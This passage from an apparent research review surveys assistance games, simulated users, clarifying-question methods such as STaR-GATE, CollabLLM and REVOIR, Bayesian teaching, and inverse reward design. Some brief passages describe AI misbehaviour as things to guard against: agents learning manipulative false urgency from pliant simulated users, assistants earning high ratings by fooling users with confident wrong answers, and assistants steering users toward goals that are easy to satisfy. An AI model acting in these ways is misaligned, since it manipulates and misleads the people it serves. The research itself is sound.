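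Zhang's method varies both. It trains six self-play agents in many kitchens and saves each at an early, middle and late stage. A new agent then practices with all these partners in many kitchens, while also learning to predict the next state of the game. The next state depends partly on the partner's move, so the agent has to learn to anticipate the partner, much as AssistanceZero does with its human-action head. In the study with 73 people, this agent scored significantly higher than the five others, even though four of them had trained in the two test kitchens and it had not. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

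In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute games of Overcooked with several kinds of agent. Scores were still generally lower than when the agents played with other AI systems. The paper attributes this to differences in the participants' experience with the game.

Overcooked is also a limited test of assistance games, because both cooks know from the start that they want to serve soup. An agent can therefore become an excellent partner without learning anything about what a particular person wants.

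### People who are still finding out what they want

Models of human behavior usually assume that a person knows what she wants and sometimes makes mistakes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to learn what she wants by trying the options. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. In the assistive version, the person asks for a machine each round, but a robot decides which one to play. The person sees the payout, while the robot sees only her requests.

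If she already knows the best machine and makes only random mistakes, the robot can play whichever machine she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that the robot's expected total loss under this rule stays finite no matter how long the game lasts. If she is still learning which machine is best, the same rule can make the robot repeat an early mistake forever.

Suppose the machines are two lunch places, and the person's first meal at the better one happens to be bad. She asks for the other place from then on. A robot that assumes her requests are well informed will keep ordering from there, so she never discovers her mistake. A more helpful robot would occasionally order from the place she stopped requesting, to let her compare. Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can do this less and less often and still end up choosing the best option almost all the time. The person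 only has to request whichever option has the best average to date more often than she requests any other.

They then simulated people playing four machines for 50 rounds, with a payout of 1 or 0 per round. For each way of learning, they trained a small neural network to act as the robot. They also trained a robot for a person who already knows the best machine, and paired it with the learners. The table shows how much each robot changed the total payout compared with no help.

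| How the simulated person chooses | Robot with the right human model | Robot that assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best machine so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win and switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each machine as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors machines that might prove better than they look | +2.43 | +1.28 |
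| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Ignoring the person's learning was worse than giving no help in four of the five cases. (The robot with the right model also slightly hurt the best learner, because its training was only approximate.)

A person who stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss plays poorly alone, but a robot can help her almost as well as anyone could. Each request she makes shows the robot whether the last machine paid out, so the robot learns everything she has seen. Across the strategies that Chan and colleagues tried, the person and robot did better together when the person's early choices revealed more about which machine was best.

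A robot can sometimes help a person without an exact model of how they learn. The robot trained for the person in the first row also helped the next three, though less in each case than a robot with the right model. But the experiments simulated every person with a simple formula. They show that a wrong assumption can make a robot do harm instead of helping, but not how often this happens with real people.

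Current simulated users for language models mostly leave out people's uncertainty about what they want, because the simulation starts with a written goal. Someone planning a wedding speech may not know whether she wants it to be funny until she has read a funny draft. An assistant trained only with simulated users whose goals are settled has little reason to learn to show her two versions.

### Why a good assistant can be a poor user

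The cheapest way to simulate a user is to ask a chatbot to play one. But developers train chatbots to be clear, thorough and cooperative, whereas real users leave things out, phrase requests oddly and stop when they have had enough. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) report that chatbots that are better assistants are worse at simulating users.

In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A user who needed the answer could not supply it. OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed in its role as a user in only 39 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had. But its opening messages were more varied than the smaller model's, and so closer to those of real people. The evidence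 therefore only shows that improving a model as an assistant does not reliably improve it as a simulated user.

Naous and colleagues instead trained a model to play the user. They started with a network that had only been pretrained, which worked better than starting with a model already trained as an assistant. They trained it to predict the user's side of 343,951 real conversations, given a short summary of what each user wanted. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, stayed in its role 94 percent of the time, and its opening messages were about as varied as real users' messages.

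GPT-4o then acted as the assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6 percent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 percent over ten conversations per task with UserLM-8b as the user. UserLM-8b spread its requests less evenly over the conversation, repeated itself more and often left out optional details.

This drop shows that the choice of simulated user can change a test score greatly, but no real users attempted these tasks, so we don't know which score is closer to what they would get. UserLM-8b also gave somewhat less of the necessary information than GPT-4o did as the simulated user, and in 44 percent of its conversations it added demands that were not in the task, such as naming a function "rabbit". Some of the failures may therefore come from defects in the simulated user. The assistant being tested, GPT-4o, is also old, and newer ones may handle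 messy requests better.

### Do more realistic simulated users lead to better assistants?

Suh and colleagues' study with real users suggests that they do. The trained assistants differed only in the simulated user they had practiced with. Participants chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language, then talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply at each turn. In a direct comparison, they preferred the assistant trained with a simulator based on real users' messages to the one trained with a role-playing chatbot 57 percent of the time.

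The gain is modest, with a margin of error of about 4 points. But at least 90 people compared each pair, and the study isolates the effect of the simulated user unusually well.

The researchers also tested the assistants on 1,024 tasks from real conversations, with other language models checking each reply against a list of requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
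| None (the untrained assistant) | 51.1% |
| Role-playing chatbot | 53.6% |
| The same, starting from a real user's first message | 56.6% |
| Role-playing chatbot with a personality, such as impatience | 57.7% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 61.5% |

A larger simulated user produced a significantly better assistant when it was trained on real users' messages, raising the figure to 64.8 percent, but not when it was a role-playing model. The advantage over the basic role-playing chatbot was greatest in creative writing, with no significant difference in mathematics or programming. This makes sense if the simulated user mainly teaches the assistant to respond to people, since a mathematics problem depends less on who is asking.

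The assistants trained with role-playing chatbots had the same weakness as the self-play cooks. When tested with the basic role-playing chatbot, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100, about the same as the assistant trained with the realistic simulator. When tested with a simulator built from other people's conversations, the first assistant scored 73.0 and the second scored 82.8. Testing an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with could help reveal this weakness before developers pay for a study with people.

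Simulated users can be unrealistic in more than their wording. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that these users often give in when an agent pushes them. If a simulated customer accepts any deal after hearing that the offer ends today, a sales agent that practices with that customer can learn that false urgency works. The researchers trained a simulated user to reason about its own goals before replying, and tested it against 11 kinds of manipulation. They report that sales and hiring agents trained with this simulated user performed better, especially with assertive customers and exacting experts.

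### Simulated users that grade the assistant

Suh's assistants got their rewards from separate judge models, but in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user supplies the reward. Before each message, the simulator writes a private note about the assistant's last reply. The note includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and whether the reply followed the instructions. The note can capture dissatisfaction that a real user might not express, as when she rephrases her request without complaining.

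Real conversation logs contain no such notes, so another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote about 239,000 of them by guessing what users had thought. The researchers then compared the simulators' ratings with real people's ratings of 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. The correlations were all modest. The smallest simulator reached 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size that was only told to act as a user. The largest simulator also reached 0.38, but its advantage over an untrained model of its size was too small to be clear.

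They used the smallest simulator to train an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, the assistant met 28.8 percent of the requirements on the same real tasks that Suh used, though a different judge scored them. Training raised this to 41.4 percent when the simulator's own ratings were the reward, and to 41.1 percent when an external judge supplied the reward. These results are too close to show which reward works better, but using the simulator's ratings took less than half as much computation.

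A role-playing chatbot with an external judge did nearly as well, at 39.8 percent. Realism therefore mattered much less here than in Suh's experiment, possibly because the simulators were smaller. The researchers did not test any of the trained assistants with people.

Letting the user grade the assistant also means that a confident wrong answer can earn a high rating, as it can from human raters, because the private notes are deliberately limited to what a user could notice, such as formatting or a forgotten instruction. In Laidlaw and colleagues' recipe, the judge has access to the task and can mark down an assistant that has fooled the user. The simulator's ratings take fewer resources to produce and may better reflect how an exchange feels, but they are a poor reward for work that the user cannot check.

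### Leaving the person more choices

Simulated users need goals, which someone has to make up. The coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues avoids this because it is trained only to increase the user's empowerment, which is the influence her actions have on what happens next. When a programmer types a line that anyone could have predicted, her typing has little influence. An assistant can write that line for her and stop when she next has a real decision to make.

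Their method turns existing programs into training examples:

1. Take a program and cut it at a random point, after $n$ tokens.
2. Have a language model estimate how likely the next tokens are, given only the program so far.
3. Keep the longest continuation that is still predictable enough.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that continuation and then stop.

The length to keep is

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

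Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far, $\hat\pi$ is the language model's joint probability for the next $i$ tokens, and $\eta$ sets how unpredictable a suggestion may be. With $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation must have a probability above about 80 percent. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three have a joint probability of 84 percent, but adding the fourth lowers it to 25 percent, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens.

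The link to empowerment is an inequality. The information that the next token $\ell_{n+1}$ carries about the future program $\ell^+$ cannot exceed the token's own unpredictability, or entropy:

$$I(\ell_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

Predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence over the result, so she loses little by letting the assistant write it. But text that is hard to predict doesn't always give her much influence either. The name of a temporary variable, for example, may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does.

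Ellis and colleagues tested the method with simulated programmers on 554 competition problems. The programmers solved more problems with the new assistants than with any alternative. On average, the success rate was nearly three times as high as with assistants trained to suggest a fixed number of tokens. But the model Gemma 3 wrote the "human" programs in the training data and also played the programmer in the main test, which probably made the programmer's next steps easier to predict. The method still beat the alternatives when a different model played the programmer.

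The study with 18 people is better evidence of usefulness. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Most preferred the empowerment assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the alternative's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from the empowerment assistant.

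The alternative was the same language model without the new training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Its suggestions were almost twice as long on average, so people may have liked the empowerment assistant mainly because it interrupted them less. The empowerment assistant they used also had a much looser setting, $\eta = 4$, which allows continuations with a probability as low as about 6 percent. The researchers chose this setting because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it, apparently because they wanted an assistant to go somewhat beyond the obvious.

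People sometimes want fewer choices. Someone who asks an app to block gambling sites wants fewer options later, and a tired parent may want dinner planned without making any decisions. Predictability can also be a bad guide to which decisions matter. If most people share a folder with their whole team, an assistant could choose the same setting for someone whose folder contains medical records.

Even when an empowerment assistant works as intended, it stops helping when more help would require knowing the person's goal. In Minecraft, it might finish a wall the player had clearly begun, but it would have to leave the decorations to her. AssistanceZero could try to infer which decorations she wanted, because it was trained with simulated people who each wanted a particular house.

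## Do language models notice what they do not know about a user's intent?

To work out which decorations a player wants, an assistant has to notice that it doesn't know yet. Chatbots face the same problem when a request has more than one reasonable meaning. They can ask the user which one they meant, pick one, or write a reply that covers several.

### How often models ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measured this with CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions that each have several valid readings. A simulated user intended one reading, and the model could ask which one before answering. The models ran as ReAct agents, which alternate written reasoning with actions and have no explicit method for deciding whether a clarifying question is worth asking.

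The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers concluded that the models use extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether they have understood the question. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and the test used short factual questions, so the pattern may differ for the strongest systems or longer tasks.

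Some models ask many questions. Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model, asked 3.8 per conversation in the same test. Its answers scored 0.49 out of 1 for correctness when it answered immediately and 0.54 when it asked questions first. It scored 0.62 when it was given the right answer and only had to rephrase it, so asking questions achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement.

An assistant can also learn what someone wants without asking, by watching what she chooses. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated user who books flights, in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user then reveals which one she prefers. They compared the models with a program that updates its beliefs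 exactly by Bayes' rule. The table shows how often each recommended the right flight on new sets of options.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would give 33 percent. Most models learned little after the first round, and neither 30 rounds nor instructions to reason step by step helped much. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

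That assumption works well for many real people. When Qiu and colleagues had 500 people choose flights, the untrained models predicted their choices well from the start but did not improve as they saw more choices. The models started with a good estimate of what people generally prefer and learned almost nothing about each individual. These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

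### When the user has not decided

Both tests assume the user knows what she wants. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem*, argue that people often turn to an assistant before they have worked out what they want. The title refers to Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse, as a sorcerer's apprentice, orders a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room. In a "Fantasia interaction", the assistant commits to one interpretation of a prompt that was only an early sign of what the user wanted.

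They describe three kinds of harm. The assistant may finish a piece of work too early, so that the user spends her time repairing it. The user may be satisfied now but worse off later, as when a burnt-out worker gets productivity tips. Or an early draft may anchor the user's thinking. For example, an applicant may keep editing the first version of a personal statement and never consider telling a different story.

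Jo and colleagues blame both training and product design. Instruction tuning treats each prompt as complete, a single text box encourages quick requests, and a subscription makes each extra prompt feel free. Their position paper draws on behavioral research and illustrative examples. It gives good reasons to expect the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

Jo and colleagues also criticize cooperative inverse reinforcement learning for assuming that people know their own reward function. The assistive bandit is an assistance game that drops this assumption, at least for someone choosing among a few options. But Jo and colleagues want assistants to help people form goals, partly by slowing them down. This would annoy someone who just wants a draft, so the assistant would still have to judge whether the user wants that help.

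### Rewarding a question by the answer it leads to

Developers can't simply reward a model for every question mark. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, reward questions that make a good final answer more likely. Their method uses three language models. The Questioner is the model in training. The Roleplayer plays a user with an invented life story, which the Questioner cannot see. The Oracle sees the life story and writes an ideal reply to the user's request. Each round of training has four steps:

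1. For each combination of request and user, the Questioner holds ten conversations with the Roleplayer, asking up to three questions in each.
2. The researchers keep the conversation that makes the ideal reply most probable.
3. The Questioner writes its own reply at the end of that conversation.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the questions and this reply, but not on the user's answers.

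The score in the second step is

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

where $t$ is the request, $s$ is the conversation, $g$ is the ideal reply and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the original model gives to it. If a vegetarian asks for a pasta recipe, a conversation that reveals her diet makes the ideal recipe more probable, so its questions score well.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 combinations of an everyday request and an invented user. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 chose its replies over the original model's on 72 percent of test tasks. When two other models simulated the user, the figures were 65 and 62 percent. The researchers did not test whether the skill carried over to other kinds of task.

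Much of the improvement seems to come from making better use of the user's answers. When the original model wrote the replies in both cases, the trained model's questions led to the preferred reply at most 57 percent of the time, and this advantage disappeared after a third round. Training on the questions alone made the model lose the ability to reply. Training on the Oracle's ideal replies led it to make up details about users, because those replies used facts that never came up in the conversation.

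The score also depends on what the Oracle puts in its replies. One user is Zara, an astrophysicist who likes sailing and has been exchanging letters with a stranger. The ideal reply to her question about job interviews mentions both the sailing and the letters. A clarifying question that uncovers the letters could therefore score well, even though the letters hardly matter for an interview.

This method also doesn't penalize the model for asking questions, and the researchers set the number of turns in advance, so the model learns what to ask but gets little practice at deciding whether to ask.

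### Looking several turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, include the user's effort in the reward. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they object that rating replies one at a time discourages questions. Their method simulates the next few turns after a message and scores the whole conversation:

$$\text{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h_j, m_j, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $m_j$ is the assistant's message, $h_j$ is the conversation before it, $f$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The score $R^*$ adds task success to a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts up to 1 for the conversation's length. This is close to the joint return in an assistance game, except that the simulation runs only a few turns ahead. Simulating two turns gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation.

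In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model replied with an incorrect program, based on a guess that she also wanted capital letters changed and common words removed. The trained model first replied with a question about her requirements. A judge that scored only immediate helpfulness rated the original model's longer reply higher, while the new reward was much higher for the question.

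Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, with GPT-4o mini playing the user. Its accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 11.0 to 16.5 percent, and its pass rate on programming tasks rose from 9.3 to 13.0 percent. When they only told the original model to ask questions, the figures were 12.5 and 11.0 percent. Engagement rose much more, but this is less informative because engagement was part of the reward.

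In the study, 201 people also wrote documents with one of the assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied than those who used the original, and took 10.4 percent less time. People using the version that was only told to ask questions took the longest, and one participant complained that it kept repeating the same questions. Some users of the trained model also had to repeat information they had already given.

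To see whether the habit carried over, the researchers took a model trained only on programming help and tested it on questions that people had labeled as ambiguous or clear.

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 52.8% | 27.7% |

After training, the gap between how often the model asked for clarification on ambiguous questions and how often it did so on clear ones grew from 7 to 25 percentage points, so some ability to recognize ambiguity carried over from programming. But the trained model also asked about more than a quarter of the clear questions.

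Whether this is an improvement depends on how common ambiguous requests are. If 50 out of 100 requests were ambiguous, the trained model would ask about 19 more useful questions than GPT-4o and 12 more needless ones. If only 10 were ambiguous, it would ask about 4 more useful questions and 21 more needless ones. Unlike a model with a fixed habit of asking, an assistant that asks when the value of information is high enough would adjust to how common ambiguity is.

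Jo and colleagues tested STaR-GATE and CollabLLM on realistic conversations. They object that such methods concentrate on finding out what the user meant, and often train models on tasks where a few questions are enough to learn everything needed. If a student who hasn't understood the material asks for the solutions to a problem set, her request is clear, and clarifying questions about it won't reveal her confusion.

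### Copying an ideal Bayesian

Qiu and colleagues tried to teach the updating of beliefs directly. Their flight task is small enough for exact calculation. A user's intent $\theta$ consists of four numbers, one for each feature of a flight, and each number can take five values from −1 to 1. Leaving out the user who cares about nothing, this gives 624 possible users. The value of a flight $o$ to the user is the sum of its features weighted by her preferences:

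$$U(o, \theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} o_k \theta_k$$

The Bayesian program starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it lowers the probability of those who would have chosen differently. If someone picks a four-hour nonstop flight for \$750 over a ten-hour flight with two stops for \$100, she may care about time, stops or both. The program keeps all these possibilities and recommends the flight with the highest average value across them.

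The researchers fine-tuned language models on conversations between this program and simulated users, a method they call Bayesian teaching. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on conversations with an oracle that always recommends the right flight. They trained the models only on flights but also tested them on hotels and on a simulated web shop with real products. The table shows how often Gemma 2 was right in the final round.

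| Task | Before training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Two other models showed the same order on all three tasks. The Bayesian program makes mistakes and the oracle is always right, yet the program was the better teacher, probably because the oracle knows things the network cannot. In the first round, nothing in the conversation reveals the user's preferences, so the network can't learn from the text why the oracle chose a particular flight. The Bayesian program's guesses depend only on what the network can also see. Andukuri and colleagues had a similar problem with ideal replies, which taught their model to invent facts about users.

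The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with four features and a hidden set of preferences. Web shopping is a stronger test because its products have long descriptions, and it would be very hard to write an exact Bayesian program covering everything a shopper might want. The improvement there suggests that the models learned something more general than how to compare flights.

The trained models also improved over successive rounds with the 500 human participants. People's choices did not always match the preferences they had stated, so every assistant did worse than with simulated users. But the models trained on the Bayesian program's guesses did better than the program itself, which handled inconsistent choices less well.

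### Do the trained networks use their beliefs?

A network could pass all these tests without anything like a belief about the user, by learning shortcuts that work for flights, hotels and shirts. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly the Gemma ones.

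The Bayesian-taught network made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84 percent of the time, and the oracle-taught network did so 69 percent of the time. The Bayesian-taught network's mistakes were also more sensible, because when it was wrong, it usually leaned toward the program's second choice.

Next, they trained simple linear models, called probes, to read the Bayesian program's beliefs from each network's internal activity. The probes worked for both trained networks, starting in the middle layers, and worked better for the Bayesian-taught one. The probes found almost nothing in the untrained network. But a successful probe only shows that the information is present, and the network might not use it.

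To test whether the network uses its beliefs about a user's preferences, the researchers altered those beliefs. They averaged the network's internal activity over 500 conversations in which the program was confident about one preference, such as a liking for low prices, and mixed this average into the activity during other conversations. If the network uses its belief, its recommendation should change only in the cases where the program's would. The Bayesian-taught network responded correctly 77 percent of the time and the oracle-taught network 52 percent, which is close to chance. Adding random activity of the same strength had almost no effect.

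In another test, the researchers used the probes to read out each network's beliefs and calculated the best recommendation from them. For the Bayesian-taught network, the calculated recommendations agreed with the program 86 percent of the time, hardly more than the 84 percent for the network's own recommendations. For the oracle-taught network, agreement rose from 69 to 78 percent, so that network had useful information about the user that it did not act on.

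This is unusually direct evidence on Shah's worry that training searches over programs and developers cannot see which one it finds. Two networks with the same starting weights and fine-tuning procedure both got much better at recommending flights, but only one clearly based its recommendations on a belief about the user. The difference came from the training signal, which suggests that developers have some influence over how a network reasons as well as how it behaves.

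The belief in the better network still only partly resembled the belief in an assistance game. It was spread over many layers and words, and changing it in one place had no effect. The network's agreement with the program fell from 84 to 56 percent when the researchers restricted it to updating round by round, but only to 68 percent when they let it gather all the evidence at once. The network therefore seems to go back over the conversation for evidence more than it keeps a running estimate.

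Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only the flight task, so they can't say whether the network uses beliefs in the same way when it recommends shirts. Bayesian teaching also needs a task for which someone can write the ideal program. And it teaches a network to learn from choices the user makes anyway, but not to decide when to ask her a question.

### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

A developer can also leave the network as it is and write the decision procedure by hand, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did with REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. In the question-answering test it works as follows:

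1. The language model proposes five things the user might mean.
2. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives a set of weights, which serve as the belief $b(\theta)$.
3. It drafts an answer and rates how good that answer would be for each possible meaning. The weighted average, minus the cost to the user of reading the answer, is the value of acting, $V_{\text{act}}$.
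4. It proposes five questions. For each question and each meaning, it simulates the user's reply, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and rates it. The average rating, minus the cost of reading and replying to the question, is the value of asking.
5. If the best question has a value $V_{\text{ask}}$ greater than $V_{\text{act}}$, REVOIR asks it and starts again with the user's reply. Otherwise it gives its answer.

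Suppose someone asks when a television show came out, and the show started on different dates in Britain, in the United States and on a streaming service. These three interpretations score 8, 6 and 6, so their weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An answer with only the British date is worth 0.9 to someone who wanted it and 0.1 to anyone else, which averages 0.42. An answer that lists all three dates is a little tedious, but worth 0.7 to everyone. Asking first leads to an answer worth 0.9, so a question is worthwhile only if its inconvenience to the user is less than 0.2. If the assistant could give only one date, the limit would be 0.48.

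Uncertainty about intent is not enough to justify a question. With GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty, whether or not this improves the answer, asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR, but their answers were about as correct as REVOIR's.

Users can set the penalty for messages through a word budget. A message within the budget carries no penalty, and the penalty then rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the budget. With Llama-3.1-8B and a small budget, REVOIR asked 1.9 questions per conversation and scored 0.54 for correctness, matching the ReAct agent's score while asking about half as many questions. With a large budget, it asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.55. The gains in correctness are small, and REVOIR's main advantage with this model is that it wastes less of the user's time.

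In another version of the test, the user could correct a wrong answer, and REVOIR included the value of a possible correction in $V_{\text{act}}$. It was the only method that needed less help from the user in this version, counting both answers to questions and corrections. The others kept asking questions that a correction would have made unnecessary.

The larger gains came in ADAPT, a household planning test where an assistant prepares meals for people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. With people's profiles as examples in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, about 6 points more than an assistant that always asked. Without examples, it satisfied about 50 percent. The fine-tuned policy, which had learned from an oracle's reflections on which questions would have helped, satisfied 44 percent.

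REVOIR did this even though it had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other assistants could ask along the way. But it looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with a later one. It also needs many calls to a language model for each decision. REVOIR has been tested only with simulated users, not real ones. When people checked 89 of the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer, they agreed with 72.

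### Goals that change during the conversation

REVOIR can ask good questions only if its guesses include something close to what the user means. Under Bayes' rule, an intent that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The standard assistance game avoids this problem by assuming that the assistant knows the full set of possible intents. It also assumes that the user's intent doesn't change.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, 2025) removes both assumptions. Its open-universe assistance game replaces the single hidden $\theta$ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. Each goal is ordinary text. A user might start with "buy cake ingredients", decide on a vanilla cake for 12 people, and then remember that one guest can't eat dairy. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has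 satisfied.

Nobody can solve such a game exactly, because the possible goals include anything a person could write. Ma and colleagues approximate a solution with a program called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue). After each exchange, a language model suggests new sets of goals and drops those that no longer fit. It then compares the remaining sets two at a time and judges which is likelier. A set gets two points for each win and two points against it for each loss. When two sets tie, both get one point for being equally likely or one against for being equally unlikely. With $\alpha$ points for and $\beta$ against, the program estimates how well a set fits as

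$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

A set with two wins, one loss and one tie between likely candidates has 5 points for and 2 against, so its estimate is about 0.71. The program treats the estimate as more reliable after more comparisons. It passes the most likely sets to another language model, which decides whether to act or keep talking. A person can read the list of goals at any time and see why the assistant did something.

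Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among the candidates, comparing pairs always ranked it first, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate worked 59 to 63 percent of the time. When a language model had to generate the candidates itself, comparing pairs succeeded only 33 percent of the time, no better than the other methods. So the difficulty is mostly in generating the right candidate. The same limit probably applies to REVOIR, which works with only five possible meanings at a time.

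In further tests on grocery shopping, household tasks and programming, at least one version of GOOD in each area did as well as or better than an assistant that only read the whole conversation, though it cost somewhat more to run. This is modest support, because when several versions are tried in each area, one may come out ahead by luck. Language models played the users and gave the scores, but human raters ranked the methods similarly on parts of the grocery and household tests.

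Letting goals change also creates a problem, because what the assistant says can influence which goals the user adopts next, and the reward counts only the goals she has at the time. An assistant that planned far enough ahead could score well by steering her toward goals that are easy to satisfy, for example by suggesting a cake that needs only ingredients already in the cart. GOOD doesn't plan like this, but the anchoring that Jo and colleagues describe could have a similar effect if the user settles for the first cake the assistant mentions.

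## Can the training signal itself be treated as uncertain evidence?

REVOIR and GOOD treat what a user says as evidence of what she wants, whereas ordinary training treats every label and score as correct, even in situations that no developer or rater considered.

A score could instead count as evidence about $\theta$, the developers' intent. It would be good evidence of what the developers want in situations that they tested or the raters saw, and weak evidence of what they want in other situations.

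### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for robots with hand-written reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects only dirt paths and grass, so she rewards the robot for getting there quickly and staying off the grass where possible. Then the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered. The value her reward function gives lava is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

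In this assistance game, the human first sees a development environment and writes a reward function for it. The robot then acts in a different environment, and both earn the true reward. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell compared the development environment to a warehouse that a company furnishes like people's homes to test a household robot.

The human model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behavior she really likes in the development environment. Let the reward for a stretch of behavior be $\theta^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ counts features such as steps on grass and $\theta$ gives the value of each. Alice writes $\tilde\theta$ for the development environment $\tilde M$, and $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of the behavior that $\tilde\theta$ produces there. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her true reward is $\theta$ is

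$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, \theta^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(\theta)}\, P(\theta)$$

The numerator is large if a designer with reward $\theta$ would have been pleased with what the robot did in development. The denominator $\tilde Z(\theta)$ sums the same quantity over every reward function she could have written, so a $\theta$ that gives all behavior a high score gets no advantage. The parameter $\beta$ sets how good the robot assumes she is at designing rewards.

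There was no lava in development, so the lava count is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every term of $\tilde Z(\theta)$, and the value of lava drops out of both. If the prior treats that value as independent of the others, the robot's belief about lava doesn't change, whatever number Alice wrote down. Its belief about grass does change, because a different value for grass would have led to different behavior.

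The denominator is hard to compute because each term requires solving a planning problem. One shortcut is to pretend that Alice demonstrated the development behavior $\beta$ times and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. Lava covered 5 percent of the test maps but was absent from the development map. Robots that used the inferred beliefs and planned cautiously entered lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw each terrain only as 50 noisy numbers. Avoiding lava was much harder when Alice had defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

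The method also helped when the stated reward relied on a coincidence. In one test, two sensors always agreed during development, but in some new cells one sensor indicated the target and the other indicated grass. A robot that took the stated reward literally could head for those cells, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

These rewards were linear and the maps were tiny. The prior also has to include a reward close to the true one, which is hard to ensure when the task is writing a good essay.

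### When uncertainty changes nothing

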